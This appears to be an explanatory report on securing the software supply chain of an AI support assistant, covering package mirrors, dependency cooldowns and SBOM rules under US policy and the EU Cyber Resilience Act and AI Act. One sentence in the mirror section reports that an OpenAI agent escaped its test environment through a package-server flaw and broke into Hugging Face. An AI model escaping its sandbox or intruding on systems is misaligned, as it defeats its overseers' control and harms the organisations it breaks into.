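Few organisations publish how much money or staff time this work takes. Semgrep gives one of the more detailed accounts, though it covers only cooldowns, not a whole mirror. One employee started in late March 2026 with a couple of code repositories, covered most of the active Python ones in a first round, and returned a couple of months later to automate the rest with an AI model. Semgrep had already archived a couple of hundred unused repositories, which shortened the job. It doesn't report the hours spent or any attack that the delay blocked, and it sells the automation tool it used. Schneider (2026), a consultant, reports in *Dependency cooldowns* that seven-day delays have worked for clients "at zero cost". But even at Semgrep someone had to configure the tools and sort out exceptions, so cooldowns do take a small amount of staff time.

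The main added expense of a mirror is staff time, because someone has to update its software, review requests and be available for urgent fixes. Storage is cheap, since the mirror needs to keep only the packages that someone has requested. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so 20 versions would need 280 gigabytes. If approvals take a week, developers will find ways around the mirror, and the company will again not know what it runs. Researchers will also find new flaws in stored packages, so these need the same nightly vulnerability check as the company's SBOMs.

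Both the mirror and the build server are valuable targets. The mirror has to reach the internet, and every build machine trusts it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped its test environment through a flaw in this kind of package server. If the lockfile's hashes are kept in Git, under different accounts from the mirror's, the next build's check will catch any stored package that an intruder has replaced. Deployment should also be controlled by a system separate from the build server, with its own administrators. Otherwise an attacker with one stolen token can take over everything, as happened at LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* adds a precaution for the deployment system, which is to check an image's signature against one exact identity instead of a loose pattern.

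Using fewer packages gives a company less to mirror and reduces its exposure to malicious releases. The malicious mistralai release in May didn't affect LiteLLM because LiteLLM sends requests directly to Mistral's service without installing Mistral's library.

### What a small team and a large operator need

A team of five can get most of the protection without running a mirror server:

- a lockfile with hashes for packages, digests for containers and exact commits for models;
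- a seven-day cooldown, with exceptions only for published advisories;
- a fixed source for every internal package, and a placeholder on PyPI under the same name;
- private copies of the approved model and the last working container, which ordinary developer accounts can't overwrite;
- one build per release, with nothing installed when the container starts and no permanent publishing keys on the build machine;
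- a named person who follows the gateway's security advisories and can install a fix within a day or two.

The last item takes the most effort and is the easiest to neglect, because it never ends.

A large operator, with hundreds of developers or sensitive data, can justify all seven steps between the public internet and production. It should run the part of the mirror that downloads packages separately from the part that serves build machines, and use a model registry that records a digest for every approved version. It also needs a fast process for urgent fixes, with people on call who can scan and approve a release within hours. It should rehearse that process and a full rollback, including the model and its search index, a few times a year, since the first attempt is likely to reveal a missing file or an expired password.

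## Who requires SBOMs, and what do the rules demand?

A company can inventory the packages it installs itself, but it depends on suppliers to disclose what is in the software it buys. In the United States, federal agencies may ask suppliers for an SBOM but usually don't have to. In the European Union, makers of most software products will have to draw one up from 11 December 2027, but they won't have to show it to customers. Neither the US nor the EU has a general law that requires an AI SBOM.

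| Document | Issued by | Date | Effect on a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14028 | US president | May 2021 | None directly; it instructs federal agencies |
| Memorandum M-26-05 | US Office of Management and Budget | 23 January 2026 | Must provide an SBOM only if an agency's contract requires it |
| Minimum elements for SBOMs | CISA and partner agencies | 29 July 2026 | Advice |
| Minimum elements for AI SBOMs | G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | May 2026 | Advice |
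| Cyber Resilience Act | European Union | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Binding; must draw up an SBOM and give it to authorities on request |
| AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Binding for high-risk systems, but requires technical documentation, not an SBOM |

### In the United States, each agency decides

Executive Order 14028 called for SBOMs in federal software purchases, but it bound agencies, not software companies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, then issued two memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16. They told agencies to get a signed statement from each supplier that it followed certain secure development practices. M-22-18 never strictly required SBOMs, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led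 and Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed in January 2025, would have required suppliers to send these statements to CISA for checking. President Trump canceled that plan in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306.

OMB's director then withdrew both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real security investment. Each agency now decides how to check its suppliers and may write contracts that require them to provide a current SBOM on request. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, so they need some of the information in an SBOM even if they don't ask for one.

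For cloud platforms, agencies that adopt such a contract term should ask for an SBOM of the running production system. This is demanding because hosted software changes often. The memorandum also refers agencies to CISA's 2025 draft of the minimum elements. CISA replaced that draft in July, so an agency that copies the reference into a contract will ask for an outdated set of fields.

Steve Lipner, who heads the software security industry group SAFECode, thought the old rules were reasonable. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the signed statement wasn't especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. SAFECode's main concern was that the statement covered too few practices. Lipner was discussing the statement, not SBOMs, and an accurate SBOM takes more work.

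Some sectors have stricter rules. A law passed in December 2022 requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to include an SBOM when they apply for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including requirements on supply-chain risks, and add them to its contracts. Those requirements apply to a supplier only once they are in its contract.

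Private standards can also require software inventories. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cites the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components inside it. If the support assistant handled card payments, the company might have to keep such an inventory even without a government requirement.

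### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network and reaches the EU market commercially. The manufacturer must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies. A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main security requirements can face a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

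CISA now also asks for transitive dependencies, so the EU minimum is much shallower. A product built on CrewAI, one of the tools that can install LiteLLM, could meet the EU minimum with an SBOM that named CrewAI but not LiteLLM. Anyone who searched that SBOM for LiteLLM during the March compromise would have found nothing. In practice, a manufacturer needs a longer list because it must also deal with vulnerabilities in the product's components throughout the support period, which is normally at least five years.

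The SBOM is part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. Authorities can request the SBOM if they need it to check compliance, but customers have no such right. European Union lawmakers wrote in the preamble that manufacturers should not have to publish the SBOM. Authorities may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to assess how much Europe depends on particular components, especially open-source ones. They would share only anonymised totals.

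The reporting duties already apply, even to products that were on the market before they began. Suppose the company had sold European customers a copy of the support assistant containing LiteLLM 1.107.0, and learned of the malware at 15:00 on 21 October 2026. Under the deadlines in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on the reporting rules, it would have had to:

1. send an early warning by 15:00 on 22 October, stating whether it suspected a malicious act;
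2. send a fuller notification by 15:00 on 24 October, with a first assessment and the measures taken;
3. send a final report within a month of that notification, including the likely cause.

The company would send these through one platform to a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and would also have to inform affected users. Authorities can't fine a small company for missing the 24-hour deadline. For a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available.

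The Commission has since added rules on when national teams may delay sharing a report, and in July 2026 it adopted non-binding guidance on the Act. Neither changes the SBOM duty. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) reports that, by 13 September, the EU had not published any of the official technical standards that would make it easier for manufacturers to show compliance.

### Who is responsible for open-source software?

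The Act's final text and the guidance spare most people who give their software away. Open-source developers had feared that the Act would burden them when the Commission proposed it in 2022. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, people who contribute code without controlling releases have no duties under the Act. An individual who publishes a free package is also outside it, and a donation link doesn't normally change that.

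Anyone who charges for the software itself is a manufacturer. Software can also count as commercial if users have to let its maker process their personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A free AI tool could therefore fall under the Act if users could run it only by letting it send their personal data to its maker for marketing.

Organisations that support open-source projects over the long term, such as some foundations, have lighter duties as "stewards". They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some incidents, but authorities can't fine them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the guidance for not exempting organisations that give a project only incidental support.

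A company that offers both a free and a paid version of its software has a steward's duties for the free one. LiteLLM's maker appears to be in this position. Stewards' duties don't start until December 2027, so the Act may not have required the company to report the malicious public release of October 2026. However, a manufacturer that had shipped that release inside its own product would have had to report it.

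Manufacturers that build products from open-source parts must do most of the work. They must check that these parts don't compromise their products, report any vulnerability they find to the maintainer, and share the fix if they write one. This could help volunteers, who would sometimes receive a fix with the bug report. The Act also allows for voluntary security attestations that would make open-source components easier to check, but Fermigier reported in September that no such scheme existed yet.

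### How the AI Act's documentation differs from an SBOM

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the documentation must cover the system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets and their origins, and testing. The developer must also describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and explain how it used or modified them.

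The result is closer to an engineering report than a parts list. If the support assistant were high-risk, its documentation might state that LiteLLM sends most questions to a fine-tuned copy of Qwen-7B and, unlike an SBOM, give the company's reasons for choosing that model. But the documentation wouldn't have to list every package's version and hash, so a scanner couldn't use it to find a malicious release.

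An ordinary support assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. A company that builds a high-risk system has to check when the duty applies, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the original date of August 2026.

### Three ways to offer the support assistant

The company's duties depend on how it supplies the assistant:

| | Sold for customers to install | Offered as a hosted service | Used only in-house |
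|---|---|---|---|
| SBOM under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Usually no | No |
| Incident reports under the Act | Yes, since September 2026 | Usually no | No |
| SBOM for a US federal customer | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it, covering the running system | Not applicable |

If the company sells the assistant, it is the manufacturer of the whole product. Its SBOM has to list LiteLLM and vLLM, but might leave out the models that generate the answers. The Act defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are numbers, so the company could argue that the fine-tuned model doesn't belong on the list. The commercial model is probably outside the product, because another company designed it and runs it remotely.

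The Act usually doesn't apply to an assistant that the company hosts, because customers never install it. But if the company also supplies an app that needs the hosted part to perform one of its functions, the Act covers the hosted part as part of the product. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, sets security duties for medium-sized and larger cloud providers, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that some services could face overlapping duties under both laws.

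Under these rules, a company that uses the assistant only in-house does not have to provide an SBOM and has no right to receive one. If it buys a commercial gateway, the vendor will have to draw up an SBOM for European regulators but can refuse to show it to the company. To get the SBOM, the company has to ask for it in the purchase contract, which the Act allows.

### Should governments require SBOMs?

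Supporters of mandates argue that suppliers have little reason to disclose their components voluntarily. Customers who can't compare the components of two products can't pay more for the one with better components, so a supplier gains nothing by choosing its components carefully. Hugging Face offers some support for this argument, because it lets publishers document their models as they wish, and Erfan and colleagues could extract dataset names for fewer than half of the models they studied.

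Critics answer that a mandate produces paperwork instead of security, as Vought argued about the old federal rules. Even Friedman complains that SBOMs go unused. Checking that an SBOM exists is far easier than checking that it is accurate, so a supplier could comply with an incomplete one that would mislead anyone who relied on it.

The other objection, about trade secrets, is weak for open-source packages, since knowing that a product contains numpy would hardly help a competitor. Training data is more sensitive. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest model developers treat its origins as a secret, and propose that suppliers record such information as a known unknown instead of dropping the field.

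The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers keep their SBOMs private, so the customers who most need to search them during an attack may never receive them. A mandate would help operators more if it required manufacturers to give paying customers access under a confidentiality agreement, even if the public never saw the files.

It is hard to tell how widely companies have adopted AI SBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce them internally, partly in anticipation of government requirements. They also cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs in June 2026. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how many organisations produce accurate SBOMs or act on them.

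### Building supply and demand together

Friedman and Leiserson argue that AI SBOMs have stalled because nobody has agreed on the minimum they should contain. SPDX and CycloneDX can already store the information, and governments have set broad goals, but suppliers don't know what customers will ask for. They think the G7's list doesn't settle this because it is voluntary and some elements, such as security controls, are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

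Their supply-side path is to agree on a short list of fields first. They suggest starting with 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, on top of a full SBOM. Names, versions, licences and direct suppliers should be fairly easy to record. A dataset's country of origin and processing history are harder, because many datasets combine material from several countries and the current owner may not know how earlier owners processed it. Without customers waiting for the result, the discussion could drag on as an academic exercise.

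The demand-side path starts with contracts that would require suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer customers' questions about it, without prescribing a file format. When researchers find a poisoned dataset, for example, a customer could ask whether the supplier's model was trained on it. This could begin immediately and would keep most details private. But customers would have to trust the answers and, in an emergency, question each supplier separately. If governments instead demanded complete AI SBOMs before anyone had agreed what they should contain, suppliers might have to prepare a different version for each customer.

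The paper therefore recommends defining the fields and planning their adoption at the same time, with a working group for each. Its model legislation allows 540 days to finalise the minimum elements and another 180 days to add them to procurement rules, so contracts would begin to require AI SBOMs almost two years after a law passed. Friedman has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but the plan makes allowance for the critics' concerns about premature mandates.

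A company choosing an AI supplier now can use the paper's sample contract language during the two-year wait. It requires the supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets and services that is detailed enough to assess new risks quickly. The company should add a deadline for answering questions, such as 24 hours, and ask for the SBOM itself, because it would otherwise be difficult to check before an attack that the supplier is keeping the inventory.
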